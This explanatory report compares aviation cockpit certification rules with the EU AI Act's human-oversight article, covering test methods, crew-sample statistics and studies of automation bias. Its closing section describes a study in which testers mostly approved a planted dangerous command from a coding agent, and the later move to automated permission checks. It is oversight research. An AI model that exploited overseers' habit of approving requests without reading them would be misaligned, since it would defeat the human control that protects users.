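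EASA also replaced all its guidance, including its advice on testing. The new version lists the same four ways of managing error, but it no longer ranks them or states that one is enough. EASA asks applicants to look for signs such as hesitation, doubt and difficulty finding information, as well as outright errors. Applicants cannot show compliance by pointing out that a feature has caused no reported trouble in service.

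The new guidance on predictability is narrower in one respect. In the 2007 version, EASA expected pilots to know what the system was doing "and why", as the FAA still does in its circular. EASA now expects them to know what the system is doing and what they did to switch that behaviour on or off. This does not help a pilot whose autopilot has changed mode by itself. EASA covers that case separately by asking that the display show enough to make the crew aware of the change, even when the automation is working normally.

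## What does Article 14 require, and how does it differ from the aviation rule?

The first paragraph of Article 14 contains its central duty, which is that a provider must design and develop a high-risk AI system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively". The European Commission's consolidated text marks no change to the article's wording from the July 2026 amendments.

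Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore a final safeguard, and a provider cannot use oversight to excuse a badly built system. The paragraph covers both the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The provider defines that purpose, much as an aircraft maker states what a new display is for, and may be tempted to define it narrowly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder because the Commission infers the purpose from sales material and public statements as well as from the manual. Terms of service that rule out high-risk uses would not help a provider whose advertising promotes them.

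Under paragraph 3, the provider must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Paragraph 1 also requires the design itself to make effective oversight possible, so a provider cannot leave everything to the deployer, as paragraph 3 alone would allow.

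### Five abilities

Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- **(a) Understand and monitor.** They must properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to spot and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** This matters most when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision.
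- **(c) Interpret the output correctly**, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.
- **(d) Decide against the system.** They must be able to leave it unused, or to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.
- **(e) Intervene or stop it**, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Abilities (d) and (e) are mostly product features, which an inspector can test by pressing the override button. Abilities (a) to (c) depend on what the overseer knows and notices, so nobody can verify them by examining the system alone. They also determine whether the buttons are useful, since an overseer who can't tell a bad output from a good one has no reason to press them.

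Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the only numerical requirement in Article 14. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most obvious users of such systems, so the exception could greatly weaken the rule in practice.

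South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires human supervision of what it calls high-impact AI, but in much less detail. It lists supervision as one of several duties and has no equivalent of the five abilities.

### Instructions for use and competent overseers

The European Commission's *Article 13*, part of its online guide to the Act, contains the rules on the instructions for use that providers give deployers. The provider must explain how accurate the system is, how it measured that accuracy, and which foreseeable circumstances could reduce it. Where appropriate, it must also report how well the system performs for specific groups of people. The instructions must describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including any that help deployers interpret the output.

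The European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same guide, lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must usually keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

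Authority is easy to overlook. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the system's recommendation may be unable to override it, even with a working override button. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart cannot show that anyone has the time or knowledge to disagree with the system.

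### A system that ranks job applicants

The European Commission's *Employment* includes a draft example of a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data, then produces scores, a list of the top five candidates, and labels such as "low fit". The Commission classes the tool as high-risk, even though recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to a passage of the guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A tool that only checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register falls under an exception for narrow procedural tasks.

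Suppose that a retailer buys a ranking tool, receives 400 applications for a manager's job, and asks one recruiter to oversee the ranking.

The provider has to design the interface so the recruiter can understand what a score means. If the number only ranks these applicants against each other, the screen should not make it look like a probability of success in the job. The recruiter needs a way to move people up or down, to ignore the ranking, and to stop the system in a safe state, which is harder to define here than for a machine with moving parts. If the tool also sends rejection emails, stopping it safely presumably means sending no more, but that doesn't help applicants who have already received one. The provider's instructions also have to describe the tool's known weaknesses, such as lower accuracy for applicants with foreign qualifications.

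The retailer has to train the recruiter and give her the authority to depart from the ranking. It must monitor the tool, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide. If the retailer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Both companies could do all this and still not know whether the oversight was effective. The applicant the tool has treated most unfairly may be a strong one ranked 212th, whom the recruiter would never see if she studied only the top five. The word "effectively" suggests that her oversight should also cover low-ranked applicants, but the retailer bought the tool so that nobody would have to read 400 applications. Reviewing a random sample of the low-ranked applications would be a sensible compromise, but Article 14 does not mention sampling. It also sets no minimum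 time per application or share of the tool's errors that the recruiter must catch, and Article 26 does not define what training makes her competent.

The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, so they do not fill these gaps. The Commission left the requirements themselves to later guidance.

### The two rules side by side

Some of Article 14's vagueness comes from its broad scope. Section 25.1302 covers only cockpits, whereas Article 14 has to work for both CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists both as high-risk examples.

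| Subject | Section 25.1302 (US text) | Article 14 and linked duties |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The crew's errors in using equipment | The system's errors, and over-reliance on its output |
| System behaviour | Predictable and unambiguous | Output that overseers can correctly interpret |
| Intervention | In a manner appropriate to the task | Disregard, override, reverse or stop |
| Feedback on the user's own actions | Required if safe operation depends on it | Not mentioned |
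| User | Qualified crew, trained on the equipment | People with the "necessary" competence, with no common qualification |
| What the assessor judges | Equipment alone and in combination | The individual AI system |
| Qualifying words | "To the extent practicable", for managing errors only | "As appropriate and proportionate", for all five abilities |
| Harm to prevent | Unsafe operation of the aircraft | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |

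The contrast in the first row is only partial, because both rules require that the user be able to intervene, and both cover a user who misreads what the machine displays. The larger gap is that Article 14 has no counterpart to paragraph (d) of the aviation rule, on helping users manage their own errors. Suppose the recruiter means to exclude applicants without a driving licence but accidentally excludes those who have one. The tool then ranks the remaining applicants correctly, so she finds nothing wrong with its output. Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to help her notice the mistake. A regulator would have to read that duty into "effectively" or into the words on foreseeable misuse.

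The FAA's rule requires predictable behaviour, while Article 14 requires the ability to interpret an output once it has appeared. The recruiter may understand today's ranking but be unable to predict how the tool would rank the same people if one of them reworded a CV. The accuracy figures in the instructions make the tool predictable only statistically. She might learn from them that it is wrong about one applicant in ten, but not which one.

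The EU could hardly have copied the aviation requirement. A pilot can learn an autopilot's limited number of modes, but a recruiter who could predict how a tool would rank every applicant would have little need for it. Even interpreting the output may not be feasible for some systems. The European Commission acknowledges in its overview that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and gives hiring as a case where this makes unfairness difficult to assess. Ability (c) allows for this by referring to the interpretation methods "available", but that wording also means a provider with poor methods may owe its customers less.

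An aircraft maker can assume a qualified crew trained on its equipment, but the provider of a ranking tool may be selling to experienced recruiters or to a shop owner who hires twice a year. The Act's separate duty on AI literacy does not set a common minimum either. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, since the July amendments, providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. A provider could design for the least experienced likely user, which would probably produce a better product, or leave the deployer to train its users.

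The AI Act goes further than the aviation rule in one respect, because Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, which section 25.1302 does not mention. A cockpit design rule can perhaps omit these because separate rules cover airlines and crews, but many AI deployers have no such rules.

Aircraft makers must show that cockpit equipment works together, but Article 14 refers only to "the high-risk AI system", although a recruiter may well use several. The Commission's examples include a background-check tool that flags unexplained gaps in employment. A ranking tool from another company might also mark an applicant down for the same gap. The recruiter would then see a low score and a risk warning, and could easily take them for two independent reasons to reject the applicant. Each provider might comply with Article 14 without seeing the other's product. The requirement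 to match oversight to the "context of use" gives a regulator some basis for objecting, but only the employer can notice the problem.

In the American aviation rule, "to the extent practicable" limits only the paragraph on managing errors. In Article 14, "as appropriate and proportionate" limits all five abilities listed, which makes the AI rule partly softer. But proportionality depends on how much harm the system could do, so it can also raise the standard for a dangerous system, whereas practicability can only reduce what the designer owes. Neither phrase applies to the duty in paragraph 1 of Article 14 to make effective oversight possible.

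The difference in the kinds of harm is probably the hardest to overcome. Investigators can establish that an aircraft stalled, but people may disagree on whether a shortlist was unfair even when they have all the facts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) shows this with a hiring example from earlier research. A provider decides that its system is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the system fails the provider's own test.

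Interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably conclude that nothing unfair had happened. The provider's threshold does not bind her. If her job is to protect fundamental rights, she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which Laux and Ruschemeier point out has so far relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. The provider, the overseer and a court could therefore reach three different conclusions about the same shortlist.

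### The dispute over automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, direct their main criticism at ability (b). As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already included the reference, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers named only this bias.

They argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Psychologists have linked automation bias to the interface's design and how it presents information, which the provider controls. But they have also linked it to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity, the social environment, and whether people have to answer for the results, most of which the deployer controls. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which is addressed to providers, and not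 in Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties.

They also object to the word "aware". A provider could treat the duty as one of notification and add a sentence about automation bias to the manual. Some measures that might work better, such as giving the recruiter fewer applications to review, do not make her more aware of anything. Warnings could also backfire by making overseers reject good recommendations. To be sure of complying with Article 14, a provider might have its system express constant doubt, and the resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and the applicants.

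Enforcement would also be difficult. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same decision without the machine. Researchers usually establish this bias through experiments, but re-creating a workplace for one legal case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information overseers received and the time stamps of their decisions. If the logs showed that the recruiter had approved 80 rejections in four minutes, an expert would probably not need an experiment to identify the bias.

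The best reply is that the three articles work together. Article 14 lets the provider identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 13 requires the provider to describe them in the instructions, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and give overseers the support they need. A provider that knows its tool becomes unsafe when recruiters rush could set a maximum number of applications per hour, and the employer would then be legally required to follow it. On this view, the provider identifies the measures because it knows the system best, and the deployer carries them out because it controls the workplace.

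The reply shows that the Act covers the causes of bias in the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier partly agree, since they think it plausible that Article 26, read with Article 14, requires deployers to address the causes they control. They also argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider should have to check that its measures work, and a notice in the manual would not be enough. That reading fits the text well, though no court has had the chance to confirm it.

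But the reply depends on providers writing demanding instructions, and they have a commercial reason not to, because a ranking tool that comes with a limit of ten applications an hour will lose sales to one without a limit. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures. If the instructions do not mention workload and the retailer gives its recruiter 600 applications a day, the provider can blame the retailer's staffing, and the retailer can answer that it followed the instructions. The duty to provide "necessary support" is probably the best argument against the retailer, but it is a vague basis for a penalty.

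Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and should cover other biases as well. DIN, Germany's standards body, has since published a draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and specifying the measures that deployers carry out. If the final version requires providers to set workload limits where these matter, it would close much of the gap between the provider's duty and the deployer's workplace.

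## How are cockpits tested for design-induced error?

Section 25.1302 has no pass mark. No instrument can measure whether a display is "unambiguous" the way engineers can measure the load at which a wing breaks, so an applicant has to agree with the regulator beforehand on what evidence would show compliance. The 2007 guidance printed in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* says that compliance with rules about human abilities is often "subject to a great deal of interpretation". EASA added that parts of its advice would sometimes conflict, and that the applicant and the agency would have to use their judgment.

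### Planning the evidence

The FAA divides the planning into four steps, which match EASA's 2007 steps. The Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft, through which the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators cooperate, opened a paper on this rule in 2018 and signed it in 2022. The paper, CATA (2018), gives the example of a cockpit with two weather displays. The navigation display shows weather up to 300 nautical miles away, but the vertical display, which shows how high the weather reaches, covers only 100.

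1. **List the features and the crew tasks they affect.** The feature here is the weather picture on the vertical display. The crew uses it to work out the height of the weather ahead.
2. **Rate novelty, complexity and integration.** A feature is novel if it brings new technology, new procedures or a new way of working for the crew. Complexity means complexity for the pilot, such as a knob with several modes. Integration is the extent to which systems depend on each other in ways that affect how the crew flies. The vertical display would probably rate high on integration, because pilots compare it with another screen.
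3. **Match each feature to a requirement.** The applicant looks for characteristics that could cause errors. The two ranges might confuse a crew, so the regulators list the display under paragraph (b), on clear information.
4. **Agree the means of compliance.** The example calls for simulator trials, to check that crews interpret the weather correctly and can still plan a new route if they have only the vertical display.

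The applicant ends up with a table that lists, for each feature, the possible error, the planned evidence and the report that will contain the results. If the regulator agrees in advance that a trial will count, the applicant receives "certification credit" for it once the regulator accepts the data.

The second step is the most questionable. Higher ratings bring closer scrutiny, so an applicant saves money by presenting a feature as simple and familiar. Novelty is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a later model that reused the Nagoya autopilot's logic would have been rated as familiar.

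### Five means of compliance

The FAA accepts five general kinds of evidence. It expects applicants to combine them where necessary, and has no formula for choosing between them.

| Means | What the applicant provides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with an approved system | A cursor control identical to one on an existing aircraft | Two approved features may clash in the same cockpit |
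| Design description | Drawings, a description of the layout, or a design philosophy | A new alert that follows an accepted alerting scheme | Often only background for other evidence |
| Calculation or analysis | A study in which nobody uses the equipment | Working out whether pilots can see the instruments | The FAA may ask for proof that the method is valid |
| Evaluation | A trial in a mock-up, laboratory, simulator or aircraft | Checking that pilots from 1.58 to 1.91 metres tall can reach the controls | The equipment may differ from the final design |
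| Test | A trial on equipment that matches the final design | Checking a darkened cockpit for reflections on the displays | In flight, crews cannot safely try every failure or find every kind of weather |

Unlike an evaluation, a test requires conformity, which means official verification that the equipment matches the design submitted for approval. The two can still look identical, with the same pilots flying the same scenario. An FAA official also attends a test, but usually just receives a report on an evaluation. Evaluations can therefore take place while the design is still easy to change. A test comes late but gives better evidence about the finished product.

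*Human factors for flight deck certification* (Harris, 2010) briefly critiques the instruments and methods for measuring compliance with the European rule. Harris recalled that the FAA's team had criticised the industry in 1996 for concentrating on the physical side of the pilot's workplace and neglecting the mental side. Most of the examples the FAA chose in 2013 to illustrate the five means also concern the physical side. Applicants have well-established ways to check reach, visibility and reflections. The FAA offered no equally concrete example of how to find out whether a crew has understood an autopilot mode, although mode confusion was one of the main reasons for the rule.

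### Same text, different practice

By 2018, the authorities had noticed while reviewing each other's approvals that they expected different things from applicants. CATA found no differences between the authorities' documents on the subject, but it rated the likely effect of the differing expectations on future projects as major.

The most serious disagreement was over how early in development a trial could count as evidence of compliance. In Europe, manufacturers showed most of their compliance during development, through repeated trials on unfinished equipment. Some other authorities attended such trials but did not count them as evidence, because the hardware, software and simulators were not final. The FAA preferred to keep the right to evaluate the finished cockpit. In extreme cases, an applicant could have to show compliance entirely through one trial at the end of development.

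Both positions are reasonable. An early simulator may not reproduce a flaw in the final software. But a manufacturer that first learns of a confusing display just before certification has a strong incentive to defend it rather than redesign it.

Applicants' methods also had problems, more than a decade after the European rule was introduced. Some applicants seemed to investigate only workload, while EASA cared more about whether crews could use the equipment properly. EASA also found that a few manufacturers, inside and outside Europe, lacked the skills to run interviews, questionnaires and observations without biasing the results.

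The guidance that the four authorities signed in June and July 2022 is closer to European practice. The authorities agreed that assessment should proceed in rounds, so that applicants can change a design and test it again. They also agreed that a single trial at the end is generally unacceptable. Applicants may receive partial credit for trials on unfinished equipment if they know how it differs from the final design and can show that the differences do not affect the result. For instance, a trial of whether pilots can reach the controls needs the right cockpit geometry but not the final electronics.

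The other authorities have agreed to accept this approach once a project's lead authority has endorsed it, unless they find that following it would not satisfy their own rules. They can still disagree about whether a particular simulator is realistic enough.

The guidance that EASA rewrote in 2023 also drew on a version it had recently adapted for helicopters.

### Inside a scenario-based trial

In a scenario-based assessment, several crews fly through realistic events while observers compare what they do with what the designers expected. The scenario writers deliberately add events, such as a system failure, bad weather or a request from air traffic control, that are likely to make crews commit visible errors or misunderstand something. To test the weather display, they might put a storm 150 nautical miles ahead, where only one of the two screens shows it, and have the controller ask the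 crew to propose a new route.

The applicant must explain the purpose of each scenario, rehearse it to check that it is realistic, and settle its details before the trial begins. Some trials test one system and others test the whole cockpit, where problems with how systems interact are more likely to appear.

At the initial briefing, the organisers tell the crews that they are assessing the cockpit and not the pilots. The organisers must not reveal details of the coming failures or ask the crews beforehand what they think of the scenarios. A pilot who expects a hydraulic failure will be watching for it, so the trial would show little about whether the alert gets a busy pilot's attention. The manufacturer's own pilots may take part, but the organisers must tell them to behave like ordinary airline pilots rather than expert advisers, which may be hard after years of looking for faults in prototypes.

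Test crews need enough training to resemble pilots qualified on the aircraft, because otherwise the manufacturer could blame any error on unfamiliarity. In a presentation on its corresponding rule for helicopters, EASA noted that American pilots do not need a type rating, a qualification for a particular model, to fly the smaller class of helicopter. Regulators could therefore assess the same design with differently prepared crews. EASA makes the applicant for certification responsible for making sure the crew knows the system.

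During the trial, the pilots wear headsets and talk to a simulated controller, and the observers do not intervene. A trained observer records what happens, perhaps using video, eye tracking or response-time measurements. Besides errors and hesitation, the observer notes unusual strategies and controls used for the wrong purpose, which can reveal a misunderstanding even if the crew eventually does the right thing.

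Observers cannot see what a pilot intended, so they debrief the pilot afterwards. The authorities want neutral, fairly open questions. For example, "What did you think was happening?" is better than "Did you find that alert confusing?", which suggests an answer.

The regulators allow questionnaires only as a supplement, because pilots do not notice all their own errors. A pilot who does not know that the autopilot is trimming against him, like those at Nagoya, will not mention it on a form. Workload ratings have a similar weakness, because a crew that has misread the active mode may feel relaxed, believing that the aircraft is doing what they asked. The regulators therefore rule out any direct conclusion about compliance with section 25.1302 from workload ratings alone.

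The applicant must address any problem that breaches a rule or could affect safety. It may leave other problems unaddressed if it documents its reasons and the authority reviews them. The joint guidance does not specify how many crews may make the same error before a feature fails the test, so the decision depends on how serious the error is and why it happened.

### Choosing the pilots

Test crews should resemble the pilots who will fly the aircraft. The joint guidance calls for a wide range of training and experience, and has applicants submit their selection criteria for approval. But it gives little detail on what the criteria should be. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) has tried to supply that detail as part of its response to reports on the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The group's members are human factors specialists from companies such as Boeing,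 Embraer and Garmin, so its advice shows what manufacturers consider workable.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gives an order of preference for certification trials:

1. Airline and other customers' pilots
2. The manufacturer's customer support pilots
3. Production test pilots who have flown for an operator
4. Other production test pilots, who check new aircraft as they leave the factory
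5. Development test pilots

Early in development, the order is roughly reversed because development test pilots know the design and are trained to spot problems. For the same reason, GAMA advises against using a development test pilot as a participant if they helped develop the design or prepare the scenarios.

GAMA recommends testing with some pilots who have close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and others who have more than 3,000, and with a mix of captains and first officers. Where practical, the pilots should come from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. Both members of a crew should preferably work for the same airline, so that differences between two companies' procedures are not mistaken for a fault in the cockpit. If only one pilot's reactions matter, a colleague who knows the script can fill the other seat.

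Five crews include only ten pilots, far too few to cover every combination of rank, experience and background. GAMA also accepts that cost, confidentiality and availability will limit the choice of pilots. Following its advice can prevent an obviously skewed group, such as ten of the manufacturer's own test pilots, but ten people are still too few to represent the world's airline pilots statistically.

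Taking part in these tests has risks for the pilots too. GAMA warns that repeated emergencies can tire them or damage their confidence. They may also learn a response that would be wrong on the aircraft they fly at work.

### What three to five crews can reveal

The regulators do not accept a trial with a single crew, because pilots differ too much. They set the minimum at three to five crews and recommend as many as practicable. GAMA suggests more than three for features that are especially novel, complex or integrated.

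If a display misleads one crew in ten in a certain situation, a trial that puts three crews through that situation will probably miss the flaw. Assuming the crews are independent, the chance that none of them is misled is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the trial has only about a 27% chance of revealing the flaw. In general, if a flaw misleads a share *p* of crews, the chance of seeing it at least once with *n* crews is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

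| Share of crews the flaw trips | Chance of seeing it with 3 crews | Chance with 5 crews | Crews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 97% | 5 |
| 3 in 10 | 66% | 83% | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 41% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 5% | 299 |

The chance of finding the flaw can be slightly lower in practice, because the minimum of three to five crews includes the authority's own crew if it takes part. Authority pilots have usually flown many types of aircraft and may be harder to confuse. If the flaw never confused them, a three-crew trial would have only two chances to find it, and the probability would drop from 27% to 19%.

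Small trials can still find serious flaws because the scenario puts every crew in the difficult situation. If a situation arises on only one flight in 10,000 but confuses half the crews who meet it, three crews would probably be enough to expose the flaw. Observers also learn from crews who hesitate and then recover. A single error can be enough to reject a display if the debriefing shows that the pilot misread it for a reason many other pilots would share.

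Repeated rounds increase the chance of catching a flaw, which is another point in favour of the European practice. Three rounds with five new crews each would have a 79% chance of catching the one-in-ten flaw, provided the feature stayed the same throughout. If the designers change the feature between rounds, the earlier crews provide much weaker evidence about the new version.

A trial without errors is very weak evidence that an error is rare. Even a flaw that causes 45% of crews to make an error has a 5% chance of causing none in a trial with five crews. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one crew in 1,000, an applicant would need almost 3,000 crews. If crews across a fleet met the situation 1,000 times a day, that error would occur about once a day. No applicant could realistically run a trial that large, so the regulators' low minimum is understandable as long as nobody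 treats a trial without errors as proof that the cockpit is safe.

### Predicting errors on paper

Applicants can also search for errors without waiting for a crew to make them. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method for this. The method is useful partly because trials can miss infrequent errors, and because steering a crew towards a particular error may reveal what is being tested. The analysis requires knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and system safety, preferably from different people.

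Take a crew that has to change heading after take-off. The team would proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Break the job into tasks.** One task is to turn a knob until the new heading appears.
2. **Go through a checklist of error types.** The list that GAMA gives as an example has eleven, such as doing something too late, in the wrong direction, too much, or on the wrong control. Here the pilot turns the knob too far and sets the wrong heading.
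3. **Work out the consequences without safeguards.** The aircraft might turn towards another one and collide with it, which would be catastrophic.
4. **Identify the safeguards.** The pilots can see the selected heading on a display, one pilot can check the other, and a collision warning system can alert them both. The team must judge whether each safeguard will be available and will work in time.
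5. **Work out the consequences again.** If the worst remaining outcome is "major", such as a significant increase in workload, or anything milder, the error is acceptable. If it is still "hazardous" or "catastrophic", the design needs more protection.

GAMA took these severity levels from equipment failure analysis, where an applicant may accept a worse outcome if the failure is rarer. GAMA left out the probability calculation, which section 25.1302's drafters had also rejected for human error.

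If an error remains hazardous after the applicant has considered every practicable safeguard, likelihood becomes relevant again. The applicant may argue that a guard, a distinctive shape or a similar feature makes the error so unlikely that it is not "reasonably expected in service", and therefore acceptable. Regulators should examine this part of the analysis most closely because the company seeking approval is judging the probability without giving a number.

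The fourth step has a similar weakness because the team must assume that pilots will notice a display or check each other's work. The people who approved the control panel linked to the Strasbourg crash made such an assumption. GAMA also recommends examining one error at a time, but the Nagoya crash followed several in a row. An analyst who considered only the accidental go-around might well have concluded that the crew would notice and recover.

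Simulator trials with crews can test such assumptions, and GAMA accepts that an applicant may still need trials with several pilots after completing the analysis. It also describes in-service experience as one of the most valuable sources of information, because it often shows that pilots interpret displays in ways the designers did not expect. In many companies, the staff who monitor in-service safety work separately from the design engineers, so GAMA recommends that companies make sure these findings reach the people designing the next cockpit.

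## How well do people oversee AI systems?

A simulator trial can expose a cockpit's flaws because the observers know what the crew should have done. Researchers test oversight of AI in a similar way, by planting errors or bias in a system's advice and recording how people respond. In recent experiments, hiring staff, doctors and programmers let many of these faults through. Overseers could do worse in everyday work because real errors are usually rarer, or better because they have more at stake.

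### Biased advice on hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white men and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified candidates' CVs were about equally strong, so an unbiased group would favour white candidates about half the time.

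The table gives the researchers' estimates for well-paid jobs. The moderate bias matches what they measured when real language models ranked CVs.

| The AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
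| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the realistic level of bias almost exactly. They resisted only the extreme level, and only slightly. Even participants who called the advice poor shifted towards it.

The test was arguably unfair to the overseers, although a real recruiter filling one vacancy is in the same position. The four candidates were equally good, so no single recommendation was wrong and participants lost nothing by following the AI. The bias was visible only across many decisions, and each participant made just three with the AI's help. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people can judge a decision biased only if they know what the unbiased decision would be, and no employer has CVs that researchers have matched for quality. The participants were members of an online panel rather than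 recruiters, though those with hiring experience did no better.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

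About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

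The participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their rejections did not target the discrimination, but an auditor who only counted overrides would have concluded that they were overseeing the AI vigorously. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

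Adding up numbers for a few euros is not much like a real job, and the AI was trained on data from only 528 people. Follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers suggest that a real workplace might be worse in one respect, because participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The European Commission (2025), which had proposed Article 14, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

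### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can usually tell which answer is right. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

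Doctors given sound advice by a language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. About 70% of participants consulted the model, NEJM Clinician reports. The scores cover all six cases, so the gap on the three with flawed advice was probably larger. If the whole difference came from those three, the gap on them was about 23 points.

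The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, only that it was not enough. It also had no group that worked without advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment that did measure unaided accuracy, among 223 health professionals. Compared with working unaided, they were much more accurate when the advice was correct and less accurate when it was wrong.

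Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

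Trainee radiologists who received wrong risk estimates from a language model chose the right next step for the patient 67% of the time, compared with 84% with correct estimates. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that diagnostic accuracy declined among trainees early in their residency but not among advanced ones. Together with the mammogram study, this suggests that expertise reduces deference by an amount that varies with the task, so even senior overseers may still defer to wrong output.

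Results from actual clinics are somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by specialists with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could tell the two sets apart only slightly better than chance, which is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. It is weak evidence about whether they would have caught a serious mistake, though, because notes can look normal even when the diagnosis is wrong.

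### Programmers who approve an agent's commands

An AI agent takes actions as well as giving advice. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission before each action by default. This gave every user a chance to stop the system before it did harm, which is close to what Article 14 requires.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more requests.

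In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests, but that alone says little about how carefully they review them, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A plan appears once and describes what the user is about to get, while a user may see sixty commands in an afternoon. Some of the rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans.

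Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

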